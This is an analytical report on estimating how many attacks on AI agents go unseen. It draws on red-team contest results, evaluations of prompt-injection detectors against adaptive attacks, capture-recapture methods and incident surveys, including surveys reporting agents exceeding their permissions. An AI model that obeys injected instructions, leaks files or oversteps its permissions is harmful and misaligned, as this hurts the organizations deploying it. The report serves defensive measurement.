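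If the company also wants to know how often staff would inform a regulator, someone has to intercept the report before it is sent. Otherwise, the study would add false cases to the public record.

### Success in a contest is not frequency in use

Public contests produce far more attacks than any one company is likely to plant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the testing company Gray Swan AI and the UK's AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

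One can describe the success rate of these attacks in several ways, all of them correct.

| What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Individual attempts | about 3.4% |
| User sessions, which can contain several attempts | 12.7% |
| User sessions with indirect prompt injection | 27.1% |
| User sessions in which the participant attacked the agent directly in the chat | 5.7% |

Every model also failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested, so the attack success rate is 100% when counted by type of behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, describes a later contest whose success rate also depends on what is counted. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, but participants could try an attack first and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, about 13% succeeded.

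As with malicious web pages, the number of compromises in ordinary use also depends on how many sessions contain an attack, which the contest results don't measure. Suppose there are 100 million agent sessions in a month and 27% of attacked sessions end in a compromise. There would be 270 compromises if one session in 100,000 were attacked, and 27,000 if one in 1,000 were.

Contest participants also have advantages that most criminals lack. In the 2025 contest, they competed for $171,800 in prizes and received immediate feedback on each attempt. In the later contest, they could read the agent's conversation before writing the attack. Dziemian and colleagues call the later contest's results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant may get only one try and no reply. But he may be able to buy the same assistant and practise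 on it for as long as he likes.

The success rates also aren't detection rates, because the participants didn't have to get past a company's security staff. But the contests are very useful for planted-attack studies, because they supply thousands of attacks written by people with a reason to be inventive.

### Do planted attacks flatter the detector?

The main objection to planted attacks is that testers mostly plant attacks they already know. The people who built the detector probably knew about the same attacks, so the detector may do much better in the test than against a real attacker with a new idea. If so, the company will divide its confirmed attacks by a detection rate that is too high and underestimate how many it missed.

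There is good evidence for this objection. Liu compared detectors' results on two public test sets, with each detector adjusted to a false alarm rate of 1%. PIGuard found 95% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with hidden instructions. It found only 2% in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent that uses tools for office work, banking and travel. A company that tested PIGuard on BIPIA and then used it to protect an agent like AgentDojo's would expect to miss one attack in 20 but would actually miss 49 in 50.

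The reason seems to be PIGuard's training data, which contained 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu removed the obvious source of bias by testing only on BIPIA attacks that were not in the training data. But these attacks came from the same source as the training examples and were hidden in the same kinds of document, so they were still similar in form.

PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 inside the results of a shopping tool, PIGuard detected 52% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 56% of those with attacks it hadn't. Training on the exact words didn't help when the text around them was new. Testers who reword the malicious sentence but always hide it in the same kind of email therefore leave the more important part, the surrounding text, unchanged.

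Some detectors did better. One from Horizon-Labs found 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in the shopping and airline simulation, although Liu found no text from either in the training data examined. The detector had, however, been trained on similar material, namely tool results with planted instructions. It found only 38% of the injections in BIPIA. Liu considers the detection rates upper bounds because the attacks were fixed and nobody had adapted them to the detectors.

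Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, including several detectors. Developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but when the researchers tailored their attacks to each one, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. The researchers had considerable computing power and often received feedback from the defence, so their results are closer to a worst case than to what an average criminal would achieve. They accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

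A detection rate depends on the mix of attackers. Suppose a detector finds 60% of attacks by people who copy old methods and 5% of attacks by people who adapt their methods. If the two groups launch equal numbers of attacks, the detector finds 32.5% overall. If the adaptive attackers then launch twice as many attacks and the others launch the same number as before, the rate falls to about 23%, even though the detector has not changed.

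More varied tests can reduce the bias. Testers can hide instructions with different aims in the kinds of emails, documents and tool results that the company uses. They can ask outside experts to write some of the attacks and adapt them based on how the detector responds. They can also check whether the detector's training data includes the attacks they plan to use, although enough had been published to do this for only two of the detectors in Liu's study.

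Secret test sets prevent developers from training on the exact attacks they contain. Gray Swan planned to keep the ranking based on its 2025 contest private and update it through later contests, and Dziemian and colleagues describe plans for new scenarios in each round. But the contest organizers gave AI companies the data on attacks against their own models to help improve those models. That's a sensible use of the data, but it means the companies have already seen those attacks. Attacks in a secret set can also take the same form as public ones, as BIPIA's unseen attacks did with those in PIGuard's training data, so a test set needs to be varied as well as secret.

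Neither remedy can cover methods that no tester has thought of, or show what mix of attacks real criminals use. The bias could also run the other way, because many of the injections that researchers have found on public web pages use well-known phrases, which a detector may catch more easily than the work of contest winners. A company could therefore test its detector on both copies of attacks found in the wild and new attacks written by experts. Suppose it has confirmed 200 real attacks, and its detector finds 60% of the copies and 20% of the new attacks. The total would be about 333 if real attacks resemble the copies, or 1,000 if they resemble the experts' attacks.

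## Can overlapping lists reveal attacks that are on none of them?

A company can plant attacks on its own systems to learn what share it misses, but nobody can do this to every company in a country. Statisticians have another method, capture-recapture, which needs only two or more incomplete lists of the same kind of event. If two organizations record attacks separately, the more their lists overlap, the fewer attacks are probably missing from both.

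### From tagged animals to listed attacks

Biologists use the method to count animals. As Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) explain in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, a biologist catches some animals, tags and releases them, and later catches a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the whole population. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second, m tagged animals in the second catch and N animals in total:

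m / n₂ ≈ n₁ / N

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one list contains 120 attacks on AI agents, another contains 80, and 16 attacks are on both. The first list includes 16 of the second list's 80 attacks, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all attacks, there would be 600 attacks in total (120 / 0.20). The two lists together contain 184 different attacks, so 416 would be on neither.

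The estimate is biased when the lists are short, and it can't be calculated at all if they have nothing in common. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the bias and avoids dividing by zero. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017), which uses it to estimate how many people visit a website through an anonymity network, gives the formula:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, this gives about 576 attacks (121 × 81 / 17 − 1). Because the lists share only 16 attacks, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 360 to 800.

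### Four assumptions behind the 600

The first assumption is that the population is closed. For animals, this means no births, deaths or migration between the two catches. For attacks, both lists must cover the same period and the same kinds of event. If one list includes failed attempts and the other only compromises, the failed attempts cannot appear on both.

Second, researchers must match the entries correctly. If they fail to recognize four of the 16 shared attacks, the estimate rises from 600 to 800. If they wrongly match four pairs of different attacks, it falls to 480. False reports can also inflate the estimate. If 20 of the second list's unmatched entries were really software faults, the correct estimate would be 450.

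The third assumption is independence, meaning that being on one list makes an attack neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption often fails. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from medicine. Death certificates and hospital discharge records both tend to include the more severe cancers, so they overlap more than independent lists would. Two clinics that serve different districts may share hardly any patients, however many people are ill.

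The odds ratio between two lists measures this dependence. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of being on the second list are three times as high for attacks on the first list as for other attacks. In the example, 104 attacks are only on the first list and 64 only on the second, so:

odds ratio = (16 × attacks on neither list) / (104 × 64)

The number on neither list is therefore 416 times the odds ratio.

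| Odds ratio | Attacks on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | about 139 | about 320 |
| 1 (independent) | 416 | 600 |
| 3 | 1,248 | about 1,430 |

All three rows fit the two lists perfectly, because the lists contain no information about attacks missing from both. An odds ratio of 3 could easily arise if both lists depended on the same newspapers.

The last assumption is that all attacks have a similar chance of being listed. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks. 200 are conspicuous and have a 50% chance of being on each list, and the other 800 are subtle and have a 5% chance. Each list would contain about 140 attacks, and 52 would be on both. The estimate would be only 377 (140 × 140 / 52), because almost all the attacks on both lists are conspicuous. Researchers who could tell the two kinds apart would estimate each separately and correctly get 200 conspicuous attacks (100 × 100 / 50)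 and 800 subtle ones (40 × 40 / 2).

### What a third list adds

With a third list, researchers can check whether the first two depend on each other. Suppose the third list contains 179 attacks, of which 2 are on both of the first two lists, 13 are only on the first, 8 are only on the second, and 156 are on neither. Among these attacks, the odds ratio between the first two lists is 3 (2 × 156 / (13 × 8)), so those two lists aren't independent.

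Of the attacks not on the third list, 14 are on both of the first two lists, 91 are only on the first, 56 are only on the second, and an unknown number are on neither. If the odds ratio is also 3 for these attacks, the unknown number is 1,092 (3 × 91 × 56 / 14). Adding the 340 attacks on at least one list gives a total of 1,432, compared with the estimate of 600 from the first two lists alone.

Researchers usually estimate the number of attacks on none of the lists with a log-linear model. Three lists give seven observed counts, one for each combination of lists an attack can be on. In the model, the logarithm of each expected count is the sum of a constant, a term for each list and a term for each pair of lists that depend on each other. That makes at most seven terms, which is as many as seven counts can determine. An eighth term would let the dependence between two lists vary with whether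 an attack is on the third, but researchers normally set it to zero. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains that with two lists, leaving out the corresponding term assumes the lists are independent, while with three it requires only that the odds ratio between two lists be the same whether or not an attack is on the third.

Data from the three lists cannot test this weaker assumption, because it concerns attacks that are on none of them. If the odds ratio outside the third list were 1 instead of 3, the total would be 704, and if it were 9, the total would be 3,616, but the seven observed counts would be the same.

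Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, object that researchers often choose models by how well they fit the lists, without justifying what each model assumes about the missing cases. They recommend publishing no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption. Sun and colleagues prefer to publish a range based on a limit that experts find believable. In the example, if the odds ratio outside the third list is between half and twice the one inside it, the total is between 886 and 2,524.

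Even with a third list, a difference of one attack can change the estimate substantially. If that list had contained three of the 16 shared attacks instead of two, the estimate would have been 2,104 instead of 1,432.

### Ransomware in the Netherlands

In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) used three lists to estimate how many ransomware attacks hit Dutch businesses. In these attacks, the attacker encrypts a victim's files to demand payment for unlocking them. The abstract gives the period as 2019 to 2023, but the data end on 31 December 2022.

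The police list contained 434 attacks after the researchers removed attempted attacks and attacks on individuals. The second list came from the country's leading incident response company, which helps victims recover, and had 69 attacks. The third had 61 attacks from leak pages, where criminals publish the names or data of victims who don't pay. The researchers matched victims by company name, size and date, and found 477 different attacks across the three lists.

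| Where the attack appears | Large companies (251 or more employees) | Medium (51–250) | Small (1–50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Incident response only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak pages only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and incident response | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak pages | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Incident response and leak pages | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 57 | 88 | 332 |

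These overlaps add up to 426 police reports, 55 incident response cases and 63 leak-page cases. Removing duplicates could explain why the first two totals are lower than the original figures, but not why the third is higher.

The lists aren't independent. Of the 11 large companies on the incident response list, 10 are also in the police records. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from just those two lists is 53 attacks on large companies, fewer than the 57 already known.

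Meurs and colleagues therefore compared six log-linear models and chose the one with the best score on a measure that rewards fit and penalizes extra terms. The chosen model allows for dependence between the police and incident response lists, and for company size affecting which companies appear on each list. It assumes no direct link between police reports and leak pages, which is questionable because a company already named on a leak page has less to lose by going to the police. If such companies report more often, the estimate is too low.

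The published totals are 138 attacks on large companies, 219 on medium ones and 2,705 on small ones, but they appear to count the attacks on the lists twice. One of the six models is simple enough to check by hand. It assumes that among companies of the same size, police reports are independent of the other two lists. For large companies, the police recorded 48 attacks and the other two lists combined contain 27, with 18 in common, so the estimated total is 72 (48 × 27 / 18). The same calculation gives 111 for medium companies and 1,182 for small ones. These results exactly match the study's comparison of models, so the figures there must be totals that already include the known attacks.

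For the chosen model, the comparison gives 81, 131 and 2,373 attacks. The study treats these figures as attacks on no list and adds the 57, 88 and 332 known attacks to them. However, fitting the chosen model to the published overlaps confirms that these figures are totals that already include the known attacks.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total as published | 138 | 219 | 2,705 |
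| Share on any list, as published | 41.4% | 40.2% | 12.3% |
| Total without double counting | 81 | 131 | 2,373 |
| Share on any list, recalculated | 71% | 67% | 14% |
| Share reported to police, recalculated | 59% | 57% | 13% |

The abstract describes the published 41.4% and 40.2% as the shares of attacks reported to the police, but these figures include attacks known only from the other two lists. Even with the published totals, the share reported to the police would be about 35% for large companies and 34% for medium ones.

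The choice of model matters at least as much as this correction. Two other models score almost as well as the chosen one. The three models give totals of 72, 81 and 169 attacks on large companies, which would mean that between 15 and 112 were on no list. For small companies, the totals are 1,182, 2,373 and 11,978. Meurs and colleagues call the estimate for small companies unreliable and say that it makes the others unstable too. When they left small companies out, they estimated 81 attacks on large companies and 130 on medium ones.

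They also compared their results with the Cybersecurity Monitor, a Statistics Netherlands survey of businesses. In the survey, 4.0% of large companies reported a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, compared with 2.3% and 1.4% of medium companies. The study's published estimates are lower, at 1.3% a year for large companies and 0.6% for medium ones. Removing the double counting reduces them to about 0.8% and 0.3%. The survey's average over the two years is about four times the corrected estimate for large companies and nearly six times the one for medium companies.

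Meurs and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two sources agree, because the survey's rates for large companies fall within their range of 2.1% to 4.7%. But each survey rate covers one year, while their range appears to cover four. Dividing their range of 55 to 123 attacks over the whole period by about 2,600 large companies gives the same percentages.

The survey's estimate may be too high, since it may include attempts and companies affected only through a supplier. The lists may also overlap for reasons the model leaves out, which would make the model's estimate too low. The sources are closer on police reporting. In the survey, 48% of large victims, 43% of medium ones and 25% of small ones went to the police.

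Ransomware is also an easy case for this method, because victims almost always notice that their files are locked. The estimate mostly counts attacks that victims knew about and kept off the lists. Many victims of attacks on AI agents may not know they were attacked.

### Inferring missing notices from differences in law

*Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) estimated missing reports without matching lists. US states have different laws on when a company must disclose a data breach. If companies in two states suffer breaches equally often, but more breaches become public in the state with the stricter law, the difference is an estimate of how many breaches stay hidden under the weaker law.

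The study used 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015, taken from a public list kept by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit. It compared the number of breaches with the number of organizations for each state and each of five sectors, using a regression that also included features of the state's law. In states where the attorney general published companies' notification letters, 43% more breaches became public. A duty to inform credit agencies was associated with 34% more, and a rule that let companies stay silent if they judged harm unlikely was associated with 21% fewer. Limits on fines made no clear difference.

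The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had published the letters, required notice to credit agencies and abolished the exemption. The actual number was 781, so an estimated 483 breaches did not become public because of weaker laws (the text rounds this up to "more than 500").

The result depends on the assumption that organizations in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. This is doubtful because the list assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters. If large companies attract more attacks and cluster in states with strict laws, the model will wrongly attribute the effect of company size to the laws.

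Bisogni and colleagues tested this by leaving out finance and general business, the sectors with the most companies active in several states. The effect of the harm exemption almost vanished and turned slightly positive, although they write that the direction of the effects did not change. The effect of publishing letters shrank and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of informing credit agencies held up better. The estimate of 483 is therefore less secure than the paper's text suggests.

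The estimate also misses breaches that companies would fail to detect or would illegally conceal under any state's law, because those breaches don't create differences between states. The Dutch data protection authority received 2,300 breach reports in the first quarter of 2017 alone, more than the 1,264 predicted for the whole United States in a year.

Researchers could eventually apply this design to AI agents if some states required companies to disclose compromises and others didn't. They would need public reports and the number of agents in use in each state. But the few dozen harmful attacks on public record are far too few to divide among 50 states and several sectors.

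### Why the registry's 115 duplicates can't supply an estimate

The 115 duplicates among the Agent Incident Registry's 602 candidates don't give a reliable estimate of how many events are missing, because the result would depend on how somebody grouped the registry's 17 kinds of source into lists. If the candidates had come from two lists of 301 each, with 115 in common, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate would be about 788 events, of which 301 would be missing from both lists. If one list had 450 candidates and the other 152, the same 115 duplicates would give an estimate of about 595 events.

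The sources also depend on one another, which can bias the estimate in either direction. A journalist may write a story from a vendor's disclosure, and a volunteer may then enter the story in an incident database. This copying makes the three sources overlap even if most attacks remain undiscovered, so the estimate comes out too low. Specialization makes it too high. For example, there is little reason to expect overlap between the CVE list, which contains software flaws, and court records, which contain disputes. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The sources also weren't random samples, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. A total would mix attacks in the wild with accidents and researchers' demonstrations, so it wouldn't be useful for studying attackers.

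A newer collection could serve as a second list. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They found 253 and verified 244. They mainly wanted to rebuild incidents offline and test whether the reported cause produces the harm. Only 10 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm involved an attacker.

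If someone compared those 10 cases with the registry's 44 harmful cases in the wild, ignoring the differences in scope, the estimated total would be 55 if eight cases were on both lists and 88 if five were. Either total would be an estimate of the attacks that someone can find by searching the web, because both teams found most of their cases that way.

Matching records across lists would also be difficult. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 records against the most detailed sources, 76 needed correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. A matching rule would probably rely on those same details. If researchers required dates and models to agree in uncorrected records, they would miss true matches and overestimate the total.

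The two best-known general databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, have the same dependence. Mengesha and colleagues think they probably draw on many of the same news sources. Allmendinger and colleagues add that incident databases give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. Both databases are therefore likely to include an attack on a famous American product and miss one on a small firm in Poland. A large overlap would make them look nearly complete, even if it resulted only from their shared news sources.

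### Attacks that can't be on any list

Even independent lists can't be used to estimate the number of attacks that have no chance of being listed. In the earlier example of 200 conspicuous and 800 subtle attacks, suppose attackers also launched 5,000 that left no trace. Both lists and their overlap would be unchanged, and so would every estimate based on them. Another list would help only if its source could find some of those 5,000.

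The number of attacks on AI agents that no source could have found may be large, because companies delete logs and a theft can look like ordinary traffic. An estimate from overlapping lists can therefore cover only attacks that at least one source could have found. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should specify which attacks it covers.

### Designing a study that could work

The surest way to make two lists independent is to create one of them by random sampling. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, call such a list an "anchor stream". They wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in a Georgia registry had had a recurrence. Hospitals' reports missed some cases and included some false ones. They drew 200 patients at random and had trained staff check their medical records. Because the draw did not depend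 on the hospitals' reports, the two lists were independent by design.

For AI agents, the registry would be all the sessions that a group of companies ran in a fixed period. One list would contain sessions that users, staff or software had flagged as attacks. The other would come from a random sample of all sessions, which reviewers would read in full without knowing which ones were flagged. The estimate by Ge and colleagues then becomes:

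attacks = flagged sessions × share of flags that are real + unflagged attacks in the sample / share of sessions sampled

Suppose the companies run a million sessions and flag 500, and a check of every flag confirms 400 attacks. Reviewers then read a random 5% of all sessions and find 15 attacks that nobody had flagged. Those 15 represent about 300 unflagged attacks across all sessions (15 / 0.05), so the estimated total is 700, with a range of roughly 570 to 900 due to sampling error. The random sample alone would contain about 35 attacks, flagged or not, and give the same estimate, but with a wider range of about 490 to 970.

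Researchers can use flags from several sources, such as customer complaints, security alerts and reports to regulators. The sample must be independent of these sources, but one source may contain reports copied from another, because the researchers merge them all into one list before comparing it with the sample.

Reading 50,000 sessions at 20 minutes each would take about 17,000 hours. Researchers could reduce the work by sampling suspicious sessions more heavily and weighting the results to compensate. The method also assumes that reviewers recognize every attack they read. If they found only 60% of attacks planted as a test, the 15 unflagged attacks would represent 500 instead of 300, and the estimated total would rise to 900.

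Before collecting data, the researchers would have to decide what counts as one attack. A malicious email that compromises agents at 500 companies could count as one campaign or 500 compromises. Counting each compromised organization once per campaign is probably best for comparing reports from different companies, but the sample of sessions needs a count of compromised sessions, so the study should record both. Each record would need the following details.

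| Detail | Matching rule |
|---|---|
| Organization | Same legal entity, with subsidiaries recorded separately |
| Session number, where both lists have it | An exact match is enough |
| Time of the agent's first harmful action | Within 48 hours; never use the date of discovery or publication |
| Agent, model and version | Same agent; a different version prompts a manual check |
| Malicious content | Same hash after removing differences in spacing and format, or a manual comparison |
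| Destination of stolen data or money | Same address or account supports a match but doesn't prove one |

Similar text isn't enough to show that two records describe the same attack. Berenberg and Bagrow used software to merge short descriptions with nearly the same meaning, which made sense because they were counting ideas. But two nearly identical malicious emails may be separate attacks on different companies. Companies could replace names and session numbers with codes generated from a shared secret key, so that an outside body could match the records without learning who was attacked. The companies would have to write the names the same way first, or the codes wouldn't match.

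Two people should independently match the same sample of records to show how often they disagree. The researchers should also repeat the estimate with a stricter and a looser matching rule and, if there are enough cases, make separate estimates for each type of attack and size of company.

If companies refuse to allow random sampling of their sessions, the next best choice is to compare three lists compiled in different ways, such as victims' reports, a model vendor's searches of its own records, and data found on attackers' servers. Before matching the lists, the researchers would have to explain how an attack gets onto each one and set limits on how strongly the lists might depend on one another. They would then publish a range for the total number of attacks based on those limits. If they can't defend any limits, they should follow Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues' advice and publish only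 the number of attacks that appear on the lists.

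## What do surveys, investigators' files and attackers' records add?

Victim surveys, like crime surveys, can find unreported attacks, because a company that has kept an attack from regulators and the press may still admit it to an interviewer who promises anonymity. They cannot find undetected attacks. If the company in the invoice example has blamed the false payment on a typing mistake, its security manager will honestly answer that nobody has attacked its agent.

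### The UK's survey of businesses

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a good model of a victim survey. The research company Ipsos drew businesses at random from a commercial database, phoned each one at least seven times unless it got an answer sooner, and asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. It surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025.

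After weighting, 43% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. DSIT gives a margin of error of up to 2.6 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. Only 7% of the businesses Ipsos tried to reach completed an interview, or 13% after an adjustment for unusable and ineligible records. The true share would be about 60% if businesses that knew of an attack were half as likely to take part as others, and about 27% if they were twice as likely. DSIT suspects, without direct evidence, that companies with serious incidents are less willing to take part.

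The 43% covers attempts as well as compromises, because Ipsos read out a list of events and asked whether any had happened, "even if they ended up having no impact on you". The list includes phishing emails that staff ignored. Of the affected businesses, 51% had experienced only phishing, and 3% of all businesses had been victims of a cybercrime other than phishing. No item on the list mentions AI. A business whose AI assistant had leaked a file after reading a malicious email might choose phishing, unauthorized access or "other", so nobody could separate attacks on agents from the rest.

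The results give weak evidence of undetected attacks. Among large businesses, 69% had identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of businesses with fewer than ten employees. DSIT thinks small businesses may be worse at noticing attacks. But large businesses also have more staff to receive malicious emails, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 40% reported the most disruptive one outside the organization. That figure depends on who counts as an outsider. Only 204 businesses in the sample had told anyone other than a parent company or an IT or security provider, while the results for each size of business imply that about 1,000 had identified an attack. If Ipsos asked all of them about reporting, only about a fifth had told anyone beyond those companies, and the 40% probably includes many that told only their IT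 provider.

Among the businesses that did tell someone else, 26% told a bank or card company, 9% told Action Fraud (the national fraud reporting service) and 6% told the police. Action Fraud and the police together would have heard from at most about 3% of the businesses that knew of an attack. The reporting rate could be 40%, 20% or 3%, depending on which recipients count.

Of the businesses that didn't report their attack, 72% thought it wasn't significant enough and 10% didn't know whom to tell. For most victims, the worst attack of the year was phishing, so the low reporting rates aren't good evidence that companies hide serious attacks. In the Dutch survey that Meurs and colleagues used for comparison, about half of the large companies hit by ransomware went to the police.

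### One answer worth $10 billion

Surveys are much less reliable when they ask how much victims lost. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that many estimates of national losses come mainly from the answers of one or two people. If researchers question 1,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, they multiply every answer by 200,000. The table applies this multiplier to invented answers.

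| Answers | Losses claimed in the sample | Contribution to the national estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 980 people lost nothing | $0 | $0 |
| 19 people lost $200 each | $3,800 | $760 million |
| 1 person claims to have lost $50,000 | $50,000 | $10 billion |

The estimate is $10.76 billion, and 93% of it comes from one person's answer. If that person really lost $500 and the interviewer typed two extra zeros, the correct estimate would be $860 million. Errors in the other direction can't offset this, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $200 loss lowers the estimate by only $40 million.

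Florêncio and Herley give a real example from a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, which reached almost 5,000 people. The survey's researchers discarded two answers that didn't describe identity theft or contradicted the rest of the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The researchers were right to check, but someone who sees only a number often can't tell a false answer from an unusual but true one.

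Honest answers can cause the same problem, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. A sample of 1,000 may include one of these victims or none, and the estimate will differ enormously as a result. The Commission's estimate of identity theft losses fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rose to $54 billion two years later.

A few false or extreme answers distort survey results most when the questions are open-ended and ask about money or the number of attacks. *Cybercrime and bad statistics* (2012), a commentary on the paper, contrasts such questions with ordinary opinion polls, where each answer has a limited effect and a few lies change the result little. A few respondents also had a large effect on NASA's survey of pilots, in which about 20 pilots supplied more than half of the reported landings on occupied runways.

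A yes-or-no question can also fail if very few people should answer yes. Suppose 1% of businesses that were never attacked wrongly say they were. If 43% really were attacked, the survey's figure rises only to 43.6%. But if attackers had compromised the agents of 0.1% of businesses, the same 1% of wrong answers would raise the figure to 1.1%, which is eleven times too high. Victims who wrongly answer no can't offset this error, because there are too few of them. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of wrong answers grows in proportion. The same calculation applies to a detector's false alarms.

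DSIT has stopped publishing mean costs because a few large answers can dominate them. It gives the median instead, which was £0 for a respondent's most disruptive attack. But it still uses the mean to estimate how many cybercrimes businesses suffered. It multiplies about 267,000 victims by a mean of 19 crimes each to get 5.19 million, although the median was 3.

That total is sensitive to extreme answers. In the previous year's survey, 12 respondents tried to give a number above 999, the highest that interviewers could record, so Ipsos raised the limit to 9,999 for several questions. With roughly 500 victims of cybercrime in the sample, a single answer of 9,999 could add about 20 to the mean and double the national total. The estimate of 267,000 victims is much less sensitive because each business can add only one victim to the sample.

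### How many companies have had an agent incident?

Several surveys have asked about AI agents directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, published two of them five days apart in April 2026. The security vendor Zenity commissioned the first, which the group announced in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Another vendor, Token Security, commissioned the second, an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

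Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) and NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) also come from vendors, while VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* comes from a technology news site. The highest figure is in Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a second-hand account of an industry report. The industry report has almost the same title as NeuralTrust's but a very different result.

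| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibberish's source | Organizations that use agents | Confirmed or suspected agent incidents | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Agent-related incidents | 65% |
| Okta | Executives | AI-related security issues or close calls | 58% |
| VentureBeat | 107 enterprises | Confirmed agent incidents (18%) or near misses (36%) | 54% |
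| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Organizations | Security incidents involving an agent | 47% |
| NeuralTrust | 160 security leaders | Agent-related breaches | 20% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the definitions. Two-thirds of VentureBeat's 54% are near misses, which may be cases where a defence worked. Its share of confirmed incidents is 18%, close to the one in five that SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports for breaches. VentureBeat's survey covered only 107 enterprises, according to a summary, AInauten's *The agent security gap*, so chance alone could put the confirmed share anywhere from 12% to 26%.

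Suspected incidents are worth counting, but separately from confirmed ones. Some are real attacks that a company couldn't prove because it had deleted the logs, while others are software faults. If the two counts are combined, readers can't tell whether a high total means many attacks or poor records.

Even a confirmed incident may not be an attack. The Zenity survey's main finding was that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organizations, which can happen without an outsider's involvement. So none of the broad percentages in the table measures the share of companies that have had agents compromised by attackers.

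Self-selection could also inflate the figures, because people who have dealt with an agent incident have more reason to answer a survey on the subject. If 5% of companies had suffered a breach and were five times as likely to respond as the others, 21% of respondents would report one. The figures can't apply to companies in general. In DSIT's survey, only 21% of UK businesses had adopted any AI tools, so far fewer than 88% could have had an incident with an agent.

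Zenity, Token Security, Okta and NeuralTrust sell products that companies might buy after reading such figures. A sponsor can influence what counts as an incident and which result goes in the headline, though this doesn't mean the answers are false. Commercial interest isn't the only reason for broad definitions, since VentureBeat isn't a security vendor and its headline figure also combines near misses with confirmed incidents.

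Another claim from 2026, whose origin is unclear, is that 54% of 750 technology leaders had experienced or suspected an agent incident and 34.9% had confirmed one. VentureBeat's survey can't be the source. It also reported 54%, but its sample was much smaller, 18% had confirmed an incident, and the rest of the 54% reported near misses rather than suspicions. If the figures from the unsourced claim are genuine, about 262 leaders had confirmed an incident and another 143 only suspected one. Without the original survey, nobody can check how the 750 were chosen or what counted as confirmation.

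The surveys are still some evidence that companies keep incidents to themselves. About 19 of the 107 enterprises in VentureBeat's survey had a confirmed incident, while the Agent Incident Registry contains only 44 harmful attacks in the wild in which a generative agent acted. Some of the 19 were probably accidents or did no harm, but so small a sample is unlikely to contain a large share of the world's cases.

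A much better survey would be fairly easy to run. DSIT could ask its random sample whether anyone had tried to manipulate an AI agent, whether the agent had acted on the attempt, and how the business found out. The main difficulty would be sample size. If 2,112 businesses took part, a fifth of them used AI, and 2% of those knew of a compromise, there would be only eight or nine cases. DSIT would need to question many more businesses that use agents and check each positive answer.

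### Do two-thirds of injections go unnoticed for 72 hours?

A widely quoted figure is that 67% of successful prompt injections go unnoticed for more than 72 hours. It is usually attributed to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit that published a report on prompt injection on 1 April 2026. Kelly, writing on the website of the company Waxell, cites this report for a figure of roughly two-thirds.

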